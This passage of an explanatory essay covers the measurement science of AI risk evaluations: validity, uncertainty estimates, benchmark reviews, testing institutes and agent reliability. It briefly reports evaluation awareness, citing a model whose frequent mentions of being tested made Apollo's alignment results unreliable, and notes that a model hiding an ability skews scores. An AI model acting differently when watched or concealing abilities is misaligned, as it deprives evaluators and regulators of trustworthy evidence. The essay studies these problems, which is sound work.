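# Metrology for AI risk: the case for a rigorous science of AI measurement

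## The argument that AI risk needs a science of measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, covers how to define units, calibrate instruments, estimate error and make results comparable between laboratories. Since about 2024, AI researchers, government testing institutes and national measurement bodies have argued that testing AI systems for dangerous abilities needs its own measurement science. Companies and regulators already use such tests to decide whether a new system is safe enough to release, but proponents think the tests are too crude for that.

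### What a measurement involves

A bathroom scale illustrates most of what metrologists care about. It measures in kilograms, a unit that is the same in every country because physicists have defined it in terms of a constant of nature. To calibrate the scale, a technician weighs a reference mass of known value and notes the error. A better laboratory has checked that reference mass against a more accurate one, and the chain of comparisons ends at a national institute. No reading is exact, so a careful user reports a range within which the true value probably lies, such as 70.4 ± 0.3 kg. This range is the measurement uncertainty. The measurement has good repeatability if the same person steps on the same scale five times in a minute and the readings agree, and good reproducibility if somebody else, using another scale in another house, gets the same figure for the same body.

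Averaging repeated readings reduces random error but not systematic error. The average of n independent readings has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of single readings, so averaging a hundred readings cuts the random error tenfold. But a scale that reads 2 kg too high will still read 2 kg too high on average after a thousand weighings, and only a comparison with something outside the scale can reveal the error.

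An AI evaluation is any structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. Like a scale, it usually produces a number. Often the test is a benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, and the number is the share of items the system got right. The resemblance to a scale mostly ends there. A score of 70% on one test of hacking skill cannot be converted into a score on another, and evaluators have no agreed reference system of known hacking skill against which to calibrate either test. They also cannot assume that the tests measure hacking skill at all. Psychologists have long studied this last problem under the name of validity, which is how well a test measures what it claims to measure.

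The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a list of research priorities for AI safety from an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The planning committee included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Section 1.5, "Metrology for AI risk assessment", uses terms from both metrology and the social sciences. It describes current approaches as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision, and benchmarks and audits as often weak in internal, external and construct validity.

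An assessment has internal validity if it measures actual capability rather than some artefact of taking the test. A model trained on the questions and answers can score well without having the skill. External validity is how well a result carries over to real use. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, illustrates a failure of external validity with Volkswagen's emissions tests. American regulators found in 2015 that some of the company's cars switched into a clean mode under laboratory test conditions but emitted nitrogen oxides at about 40 times the US limit on the road. Such a laboratory result can be perfectly repeatable and still useless for predicting real emissions. A test has construct validity if it captures the abstract concept it is named after, such as deception or a tendency to seek power. A deception test that only counted false statements would count honest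 mistakes as lies.

### The argument in four steps

Section 1.5 and the pages around it amount to an argument of this form:

1. Laws and company safety policies tie expensive decisions about AI systems to the results of tests.
2. The tests now in use lack standardisation, repeatability, precision and validity.
3. Better measurement would reduce uncertainty, allow smaller safety margins and make systems comparable with one another.
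4. Governments, companies and research funders should therefore build the science that would provide it.

Decisions about AI systems already depend on tests. As the *Singapore Consensus* notes, the European Union's AI rules and the published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all require developers to assess risk. Many of these rules and policies set a risk threshold, a level of risk at which the developer must act, and define it in terms of test results. For example, if a system can substantially help a malicious user carry out a cyberattack, the developer may have to treat the risk as unacceptable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that these assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. It also reports that some companies have recently revised their safety frameworks when their models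 crossed the old thresholds. This weakens the case for better measurement, because a more precise result is less useful if the developer can change the threshold after seeing it.

That present tests fall short is also a factual claim. *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), a post by the AI alignment organisation Apollo Research, gives some of the plainest evidence. It cited experiments in which subtle changes to a prompt's format moved the accuracy of several open models by up to 76 percentage points. It also cited Anthropic's observation that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a stray space, could shift a score by about 5 points. The ranking of models also depended on the procedure. Google's Gemini Ultra set a record on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across many academic subjects, with one prompting technique. When the testers instead sampled 32 answers from each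 model and took the majority vote, OpenAI's GPT-4 came out ahead. Days later, Microsoft published another prompting technique that narrowly beat the record.

This is a serious problem for tests of danger, because the evaluator usually wants to know the most a model can do. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for prompting and equipping a model so that it shows its real ability, and each new elicitation technique casts doubt on every earlier finding that a model could not do something. Apollo's figures describe models from 2023 and before, and 76 points was the extreme case, so they do not show the size of the error today. The underlying complaint is less dated, since the 2026 edition still calls AI auditing immature. It also reports consistent gaps between agents' benchmark results and their reliability in real tasks, and cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against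 the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in production.

The promised benefits, including smaller safety margins, are a forecast. Suppose a developer must act once a model's true score on some scale of danger reaches T, and the test has a standard uncertainty of u. A cautious developer will act when the measured score reaches T − ku, where k is the degree of caution. If T is 60, k is 2 and u is 10, the developer has to act at a measured score of 40. Reducing u to 3 raises that threshold to 54, so a model that scores 50 can go ahead instead of being held back. The case for metrology therefore appeals to companies that want to ship products as well as to people who worry about those products.

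But the sum works only if u is mostly the kind of uncertainty that better testing can reduce. If the largest doubt is about how a test score relates to harm in the world, a more repeatable score barely changes the margin. Careful measurement can also widen the stated uncertainty at first, by exposing errors that nobody had counted. And some risks can't be handled this way. Quantitative risk assessment developed largely in the insurance industry, and as the *Singapore Consensus* points out, insurers' methods suit harms that can be priced in money and can miss those that arise when several risks interact or when a whole system fails.

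The recommendation to build the science needs a further assumption, which is that the science can arrive in time to be of use.

### From "science of evals" to metrology and back

Apollo Research published its call on 22 January 2024, more than a year before the first Consensus. It described the evaluations of the day as much more an art than a science. Its reasoning was partly legal. A company that cannot release a product because of a test result may fight the decision in court, and Apollo thought those evaluations would not hold up there.

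Apollo used aviation as its model for what should happen. In the early twentieth century, pioneers were mainly trying to get aeroplanes to fly at all. Between about 1920 and 1950, governments and industry agreed on basic norms, with the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944 as landmarks. Regulators enforced detailed safety standards backed by statistical analysis only after about 1960. Apollo calls a field at that last stage "ready for law". Its practitioners can state what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers and how well the result holds in new conditions. They may also be able to support specific claims, for example that a bad outcome has a probability below 1 in 10,000 in normal use.

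The post also hinted at a possible unit of measurement, the amount of computation needed to draw a given behaviour out of a model with the best known methods. A commenter on *we need a science of evals*, the LessWrong copy of the post, developed a similar idea. Computation would put very different attacks on one scale, from rewording prompts to tampering with a model's internal activity. A developer could then state how many operations of the most efficient attack a model withstands. The commenter conceded that an undiscovered attack might need less computation. Another comment raised the possibility that even a "mature" science of evaluation might lack something that only a later breakthrough would supply. If so, standardising early is risky, because laboratories could come to agree closely on the wrong quantity.

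Researchers who had worked on AI evaluation for years had a different reservation. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter for the field, applauded Apollo's initiative but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". The charge has some substance. Specialists in natural language processing were arguing about evaluation methods in the 1980s and 1990s. Two months before Apollo's post, Schellaert, Orallo and colleagues (2023), in *2023 November “AI Evaluation” Digest*, had pointed readers to a position paper that urged evaluators of general-purpose AI to adopt psychometrics, the discipline behind intelligence and personality tests. But Apollo's post does credit decades of benchmarking and the audits of researchers who study algorithmic bias, and it describes only the testing of dangerous capabilities as "very young". The history is mostly useful as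 a guide to where to look for methods. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) looks to the cognitive sciences and examines the difficulties of applying their approaches to general-purpose systems. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on the history of other sciences, in which researchers refine their instruments over time, and contrasts this with AI's static benchmarks, which everyone expects to be obsolete within months.

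The 2025 Consensus used the word "metrology" in a heading. Its overview listed three lines of research on risk assessment: measuring the impact of AI systems, enhancing metrology so that the measurements are precise and repeatable, and making third-party audits possible. The corresponding sentence in the 2026 edition, published in July 2026, keeps impact measurement and audits but omits metrology. The 2026 edition instead covers the problems of metrology under "System Evaluations", which calls for reproducible benchmarks and for reports that document the system version, test environment, elicitation procedure and success criteria.

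It also discusses two difficulties that do not arise when measuring weight. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo concluded its results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The other is that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so any error underestimates the danger. Averaging more runs of the same test does not correct this error.

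Aviation took around half a century to pass through Apollo's stages, but the 2026 Consensus suggests that better evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. Researchers will therefore have to deliver useful parts of the science long before the field is mature.

### Who is building it

Three public bodies have taken on much of the work. The broadest is a network of government testing institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its stated mission was to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to reduce harm. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best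 practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported the Network's change of name. The Network was following its two most prominent members, the American and British institutes, which had already removed "safety" from their names, though it may also have had other reasons. Its task now is to build internationally recognised approaches to measuring and evaluating advanced AI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members completed a first best-practice document, for third-party evaluators, around the time of their 2026 meeting in Seoul.

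In the United States, the work belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national measurement institute. NIST's US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest name matches an executive order of September 2026. In it, President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). In CAISSI's documents, "SI" therefore covers the commercial systems usually called AI.

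CAISI's mandate is to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, help industry write voluntary standards, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help secure US dominance of international standards. This national interest gives other countries a reason to want results that their own laboratories can reproduce, even though it does not make CAISI's measurements wrong.

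The newest of the three is the Centre for AI Measurement, which the UK's National Physical Laboratory launched in November 2026. The laboratory maintains Britain's national measurement standards. Its established work is calibration, which connects ordinary instruments to those standards through a chain of comparisons, but AI testing does not yet have such a chain.

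## Deciding what is measured and choosing a test for it

An evaluator has to decide what a test score should describe before asking how accurate it is. Many leave this decision implicit in their choice of benchmark. The international network of government testing institutes set out a procedure for making it in July 2026. Political scientists have an older method for the hardest part, turning a vague idea into something a scorer can count.

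### Choosing a test of cyberattack skill

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the use of existing, automatically scored tests. It builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST released for comment in January 2026. Evaluators should first decide why they are testing, then what construct (which ability or tendency) they want to measure, and then whether a given test measures it. This procedure is better suited to measuring cyberattack skill than deception, because the Network excludes tests of how a model tends to behave.

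Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model would help a criminal of modest skill break into a small company's computers. This purpose rules out tests that only rank models. A ranking is enough for a security firm choosing between two models, but the regulator needs to know how a score relates to what the criminal could do.

"Cyberattack skill" is too vague to serve as the construct. A usable definition might be the ability to take control of a networked computer that has publicly known but unrepaired flaws, using standard tools, within a fixed budget and without human help. The Network also asks evaluators to state what they exclude. This definition excludes tricking employees by email and finding unknown flaws, so a low score would not show that a model lacks either skill. The evaluator should also score the parts of the ability separately, such as finding the flaw, writing code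 to exploit it and spreading to other machines, because a model that fails only at spreading could still be useful to a criminal who can do that part without help.

The evaluator then surveys the public benchmarks, inspects their items by hand where possible, and notes whether each one measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts some outcome of interest. A multiple-choice examination on computer security is cheap and software can mark it, but it tests only knowledge. The Network warns that automatic scoring draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, so the evaluator should use the examination only for screening. "Capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, come closer to the construct. But solutions to old puzzles are online, where a model may have trained on them. The benchmark also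 stops separating the leading models if they solve nearly all the puzzles. A simulated company network matches the definition best, but it is expensive, and an evaluator who can afford only a few will get a statistically weak result. It also tests an agent, meaning a model that uses tools over many steps, and the Network refers evaluators to further guidance for agents.

Whichever test the evaluator chooses, they need a baseline of how human professionals do on the same tasks. Without it, nobody can tell whether a score of 10% is alarming.

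The procedure can also end with every candidate test rejected, and the Network's document does not cover how to build a new one. This outcome is likely for some of the gravest risks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks that found none on the capabilities most relevant to losing control of an AI system, including evading human oversight and self-replication.

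### From a vague idea to a scoring rule

The Network tells evaluators to define the construct precisely. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes how, extending a method that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. Adcock and Collier thought their colleagues paid too little attention to whether reported figures reflected the concepts they were meant to measure.

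The method starts from the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word. The researcher narrows this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition tied to observable things. The researcher then uses the definition to write an annotation procedure, the instructions for scoring a single case, and applies the procedure to real cases. Errors can enter at each step, and writing the steps down separately makes it easier to find where they entered.

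Sycophancy, for example, is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The background concept includes flattery, deference and insincere agreement. A reasonable definition would be that the model gives a more favourable judgement because the user has revealed which answer they would like. Suppose an evaluator scores sycophancy by counting the compliments, thanks and softened phrases in a model's replies. The evaluator can see before running any model that this rule measures courtesy rather than a change in judgement. A better rule would ask the model the same question with and without the user's opinion, and count how often its judgement changes.

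Without a written definition, the evaluator would have nothing to compare the scoring rule with. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, find that researchers throughout machine learning often skip this step and go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They also describe discriminant validity, which is the degree to which a test's results differ suitably from those of tests of other concepts. To check this for a sycophancy test, the evaluator can score a polite reply that isn't sycophantic, such as "That's a thoughtful plan, but the dose would be dangerous", and a sycophantic reply that is barely polite, such as "Yep, you're right" in answer to a false claim. If the first reply gets the higher sycophancy score, the test is measuring politeness.

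Some overlap between sycophancy and warmth is to be expected, however. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate chatbots in written conversations, and developed an eight-item scale with three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In one of their studies, chatbots instructed to agree and flatter scored 4.46 out of 5 on uncritical agreement, while chatbots instructed to challenge the user scored 2.70. Their excitement scores were much closer, at 3.93 and 3.51, so a test of excitement alone would have mostly missed the difference. Raters who found a chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more agreeable (the correlation was 0.47 in that study and 0.26 in the next), though the researchers did not measure politeness itself. A sycophancy test unrelated to warmth would therefore also be suspect.

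Real tests have subtler problems than counting compliments. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. Software labels each reply by matching keywords and gives 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. The study's definition counts agreement whether or not the user is right, so a model that agrees because the opinion is sound scores the same as one that gives in to the user. The study also compares the software's labels with human ones. This can reveal misread replies, but not whether agreement was the right thing to count.

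Chouldechova and colleagues extend the method beyond the concept. They describe every measurement task as finding the amount of a concept in instances from a population, and want all four terms specified. A sycophancy rate might describe single replies or whole conversations, and the conversations might come from ordinary users or from testers trying to provoke sycophancy. A rate from the testers' conversations would greatly overstate how often ordinary users meet sycophancy, but it may be the right figure for someone worried about the worst case. The framework does not help with choosing between these tasks or deciding what to do with the result, which its creators list as limitations.

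### How existing benchmarks measure up

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) made the largest check of whether benchmark designers take these steps. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened them down to 522, and 29 experts chose 445 for full review. The experts coded the papers against 21 questions about what the benchmark was for, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers claimed.

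Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from easily available data, which can unintentionally bias a test. For instance, questions from an exam that forbids calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them does not predict performance on harder numbers.

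These shares are less exact than the decimals suggest. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The sample also omits tests that AI companies released without peer review. The review mostly covers what designers wrote, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has argued that it is. Still, the Network evidently found the diagnosis useful, since several of its instructions on defining a construct match Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word.

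Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity more directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that did not separate the models or gave unreliable results, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Valid tests of the same concept should rank models similarly, and tests of different concepts should agree less. Benchmarks with the same capability label, such as reasoning or knowledge, did agree, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks that had a different label. Benchmarks with the same safety label often agreed weakly, and some pairs of tests of refusal or bias were negatively correlated.

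When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, the ranking was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In one BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

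Scoring methods also mattered. Whether a language model graded the answers was a better predictor of how similar two benchmarks were than whether they shared a concept. Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement as proof of a bad test, because a safety concept may have several independent parts. The Apgar score for newborn babies similarly adds up five signs that need not vary together. An evaluator who finds weak agreement should examine the items more closely before choosing or rejecting the test.

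### Using scores to forecast progress

Forecasters also need a score to keep its meaning over time. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026. It records 144 events, such as releases, results and corrections to tests, with their sources.

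Costa wanted to relate the computation used to train a system to its "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. Only seven of the 62 systems had figures for both. Companies had not published training computation for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 systems with openly available weights had a time horizon.

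Revisions to the tests caused more trouble. When METR replaced version 1.0 of its measure with 1.1, seven systems had results on both. A line relating the logarithms of the new results to those of the old had a slope of 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The slope would have been 1 if the new version had multiplied every result by the same constant. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and a forecaster who joined the two series without correction would see progress that came partly from the change of test. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

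METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. These results share tasks and procedures, so they can share errors. Costa chose the systems partly for the forecast that failed, so the percentages do not describe the whole field. The audit also does not rule out forecasting. A forecaster can relate scores to release dates instead of training computation, though changes between test versions would still be a problem.

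### Three research programmes

Researchers who want to repair this draw on different traditions, and they would count different things as success.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, begins with mathematics. In the representational theory of measurement, to measure is to assign numbers so that they preserve some relation between real things. For capability, a researcher would look for a function φ such that φ(A) ≥ φ(B) exactly when system A is at least as capable as system B. The properties of the relation determine what the numbers mean:

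| Scale | What it supports | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Sorting into kinds | Type of architecture |
| Ordinal | Order only | Place on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Comparing differences | A hypothetical capability score with an arbitrary zero |
| Ratio | "Twice as much" | Training time, energy use |

Perrier would require everyone who reports a measurement to declare what they are measuring, which numbers represent it, how those numbers correspond to it and which changes of scale leave the meaning intact. Instruments for physical quantities such as energy would be calibrated to international units. The proposal would succeed if it produced scales that let laboratories compare systems and engineers apply standard risk calculations. A proof that some property cannot be put on a scale would also be useful, because it would identify something hard to control. The proposal is still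 an outline, and Perrier has not built such a scale for any dangerous capability.

The group around Chouldechova and Wallach aims more modestly for a measurement whose definition and scoring other people can inspect and dispute, with evidence that it is valid for one particular use. They separate the definition from the scoring partly so that policymakers and affected communities can argue about the definition without reading code. Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, except that decisions with higher stakes need a higher standard. Two careful teams could therefore define deception differently and both be right for their own purposes, which is a problem for a regulator who wants one threshold.

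Stanford University's AI Measurement Science group (AIMS) applies psychometrics to AI. AIMS's *AI Measurement Science* treats evaluation as inferring a hidden property, such as ability, from observed responses. The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test item. In the simplest version of item response theory, the probability that model i answers item j correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

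where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal the probability is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher it is 73%. Fitting the whole table estimates both at once, so two models can be compared even if they took different items, provided that enough of the items overlap.

This programme has the clearest test of success, which is predicting results the researcher has not seen. In *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, scheduled to run from September to the end of November 2026, AIMS asks entrants for the probability that a given system will answer a new item correctly and scores them by average squared error. A constant guess of 50% gets 0.25. But good prediction does not establish validity. A statistical model could predict perfectly which systems will pass the politeness test described above, even though that test does not measure sycophancy.

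### Whether capability has a unit

All three programmes face the objection that AI capability has no unit and may not be a stable quantity, so the comparison with physics is misleading. Unlike an object's mass, which is the same whichever scale is used, a model's hacking ability changes with its tools, its budget and the wording of the prompt. If one model is better at attacking websites and another at breaking encryption, no single number can rank them. Perrier lists these problems among the obstacles to the formal theory, along with the fact that systems can keep changing after a test.

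The usual reply is that other fields measure abilities without physical units. AIMS points to psychologists, who learned to separate a person's ability from a test's difficulty, and to educators, who learned to compare pupils across different tests and years. Examiners can put two exams on one scale by including some of the same questions in both. The formula above also supplies a unit of sorts, since one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on any item by about 2.7.

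This reply involves several concessions. The unit exists only where the formula fits the data, and the zero is arbitrary, so nobody can say that one model is twice as capable as another. No constant of nature fixes the scale, so its stability depends on shared items or shared systems, and Costa found few of these. Examiners who test people can also calibrate a test on thousands of separate individuals, while AI evaluators have dozens of models, many of them closely related. Costa cites simulations in which item response estimates became unstable under such conditions.

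Whether there is one quantity to estimate is an empirical question, and the answer seems to differ between capability and safety. Desai and colleagues compared capability benchmarks that rank models so similarly that a general ability may underlie many of them. The safety benchmarks they compared mostly lack this pattern, so the objection to a single score is stronger for safety than for capability.

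Regulators often do not need a unit of measurement. To find that a model has crossed a threshold, they only need to know that it is at least as capable as some reference, such as a competent human attacker or an earlier model whose risks they have already assessed. An ordinal scale is enough for that, provided the evaluator retests the reference whenever the test changes.

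## Getting a figure that others can reproduce

If a laboratory reports that a model scored 80% on a test, a second laboratory should be able to repeat the test and get about the same score. How close the second score should be depends on the uncertainty of the first. The first laboratory therefore has to estimate that uncertainty and record the test in enough detail for others to run it.

### Two kinds of accuracy

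A score's uncertainty depends on what the score estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that the benchmark might have contained. A regulator worried about cyberattacks usually wants generalised accuracy, because criminals will also exploit flaws that are not in the test.

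Scores vary for two reasons. A model generates its words partly at random, so it may get the same question right once and wrong the next time, which is called within-item variance. It is also more likely to answer some questions correctly than others, which produces between-item variance. Only within-item variance makes benchmark accuracy uncertain, because the questions stay the same. Both kinds make generalised accuracy uncertain, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder.

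Take an invented benchmark with n = 200 items. A model attempts each item K = 10 times and gets 80% of its attempts right, with a between-item variance of 0.10 and a within-item variance of 0.06. The variance of the average score is then:

- for benchmark accuracy, 0.06/(nK) = 0.00003
- for generalised accuracy, 0.10/n + 0.06/(nK) = 0.00053

The square root of each is the standard error, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% range. The model's benchmark accuracy is 80% ± 1.1 points, but its generalised accuracy is 80% ± 4.5 points. Other ways of running the test would give these ranges:

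| Items | Trials per item | Total attempts | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±3.4 | ±5.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | ±1.1 | ±4.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | ±0.3 | ±4.4 |
| 800 | 10 | 8,000 | ±0.5 | ±2.3 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±1.1 | ±1.8 |

Going from 10 trials per item to 100 costs ten times as much and narrows the range for generalised accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Spreading the original 2,000 attempts over 2,000 different items would narrow the range to ±1.8 points, but it would require writing and checking 1,800 more items.

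Evaluators commonly divide the standard deviation of the results by √n. With one trial per item, this gives ±5.5 points in the example. That range is right for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, where it should be ±3.4 points. The usual formula includes the variation in difficulty between items, as if the items had been drawn at random, but every model faces the same items.

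Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on benchmarks of science (GPQA-Diamond), reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) and multilingual knowledge (Global-MMLU Lite). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, the usual error bars on the GPQA-Diamond results were much wider than the correct ones for benchmark accuracy. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark without being clearly better at the kind of question it contains.

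The study also used generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. They resemble the item response formula in the previous section, but also assume that the questions' difficulties come from a common distribution. The mixed models gave about the same generalised accuracies as simpler methods, with narrower ranges. The analysis also showed that chemistry was the hardest part of GPQA-Diamond for the 22 AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions would be hard for those models.

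Mixed-effects models can also separate the two kinds of variance. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid arguments. The models were more consistent on each question in the table task than in the argument task, but their scores varied more between questions. An evaluator could therefore improve the estimate for the table task by adding questions.

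The narrower ranges depend on extra assumptions, typically that question difficulties follow a bell curve and that the questions are independent. If twenty questions are variants of one template, the benchmark has fewer independent items than it seems to, and the stated range will be too narrow. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. But every estimate of generalised accuracy also depends on the benchmark being a fair sample of some wider population, and benchmark writers rarely draw their questions at random, so the ±4.5 points don't include any bias in how they chose them.

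### Whether to give every model the same prompt

These ranges also apply only if the prompt, tools and settings stay the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score all models' answers by the same criteria, but says the choice of whether to give every model the same prompts should depend on the purpose of the test.

Identical prompts are right when the evaluator wants to compare models under the same conditions. For example, a company that will use one set of instructions with whichever model it buys should test all the candidates with those instructions. If the evaluator wants to find the most each model can do, as in most tests of dangerous capabilities, the prompts should be tuned for each model. A prompt that works well for one model may lead another to refuse or misunderstand the task, and the low score would then be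 poor evidence of its ability. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator can use the same tuning procedure and budget for every model.

Tuning can also inflate scores. If an evaluator tries twenty prompts and reports the best result, luck probably accounts for some of the winning prompt's lead. The Network therefore recommends splitting the items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of all items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. It calls failure to keep these sets separate one of the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation.

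Splitting the items makes the final score less precise. In the invented benchmark, only a quarter of the 200 items, or 50, are used for the final score, which doubles the range for generalised accuracy to about ±9 points. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb because the number of items available for tuning matters more than their share, so an evaluator with thousands of items can tune on a much smaller fraction.

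For others to judge whether the test was fair, the evaluator has to document each change to the prompt or settings, the reason for it and its effect, including the versions they discarded. The record should also cover:

- the model version, the company serving it and any known serving details, because providers can run the same model with different capabilities
- the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks words), the reasoning effort and the number of trials
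- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them
- how the evaluator combined several attempts into one score
- full logs of the model's work and of any AI judge's grading

Even good records cannot show that the tuning found everything a model can do. A model that hides an ability causes a systematic error, which matters most when the score is used to make a decision about risk.

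### How repeatable agents are

Agents take many steps, so a small difference early in a run can change every later step. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA (165 general assistant tasks) and τ-bench (26 customer service tasks). Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Temperature zero removes the deliberate randomness, but rounding errors and server load can still change the output.

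The score for consistency of outcomes is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task gets 1, one that succeeds four times in five gets 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five gets 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

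Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. The overall reliability index averages consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own success. Over two years of releases, it improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. A different weighting could change that trend, but it would not change the low consistency scores. The study also used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, for each benchmark.

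The Princeton group behind the study sent its findings to NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The group argues that evaluators should not present a single run as proof of a reliable capability, and points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In the invented benchmark, an agent that always failed the same 40 items would score 80%, and so would an agent with an 80% chance of passing each item. A company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but it could not predict when the second would fail.

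A model's inconsistency is less reassuring when the task is an attack, because the attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and the attempts are independent, a criminal who tries ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. Testing long series of attempts is expensive, so Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate the results from short ones. They fit a distribution to the success rates of all the questions in a benchmark and use it to predict results over more attempts. With five attempts at each of 3,600 science questions, they predicted performance over 60 attempts with an average error of 1.4 points. Applying each question's observed success rate directly gave an error of 13.7 points. But on a benchmark of 30 mathematics problems, the method's 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, because 30 problems are too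 few to represent the wider population.

More tasks do not always help, however. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. They wanted to know whether a ranking of models would survive a change of tasks or scaffolds. For one benchmark, they define the reliability of the ranking as

M / (M + T/nₜ + S/nₛ + R/(nₜnₛ)),

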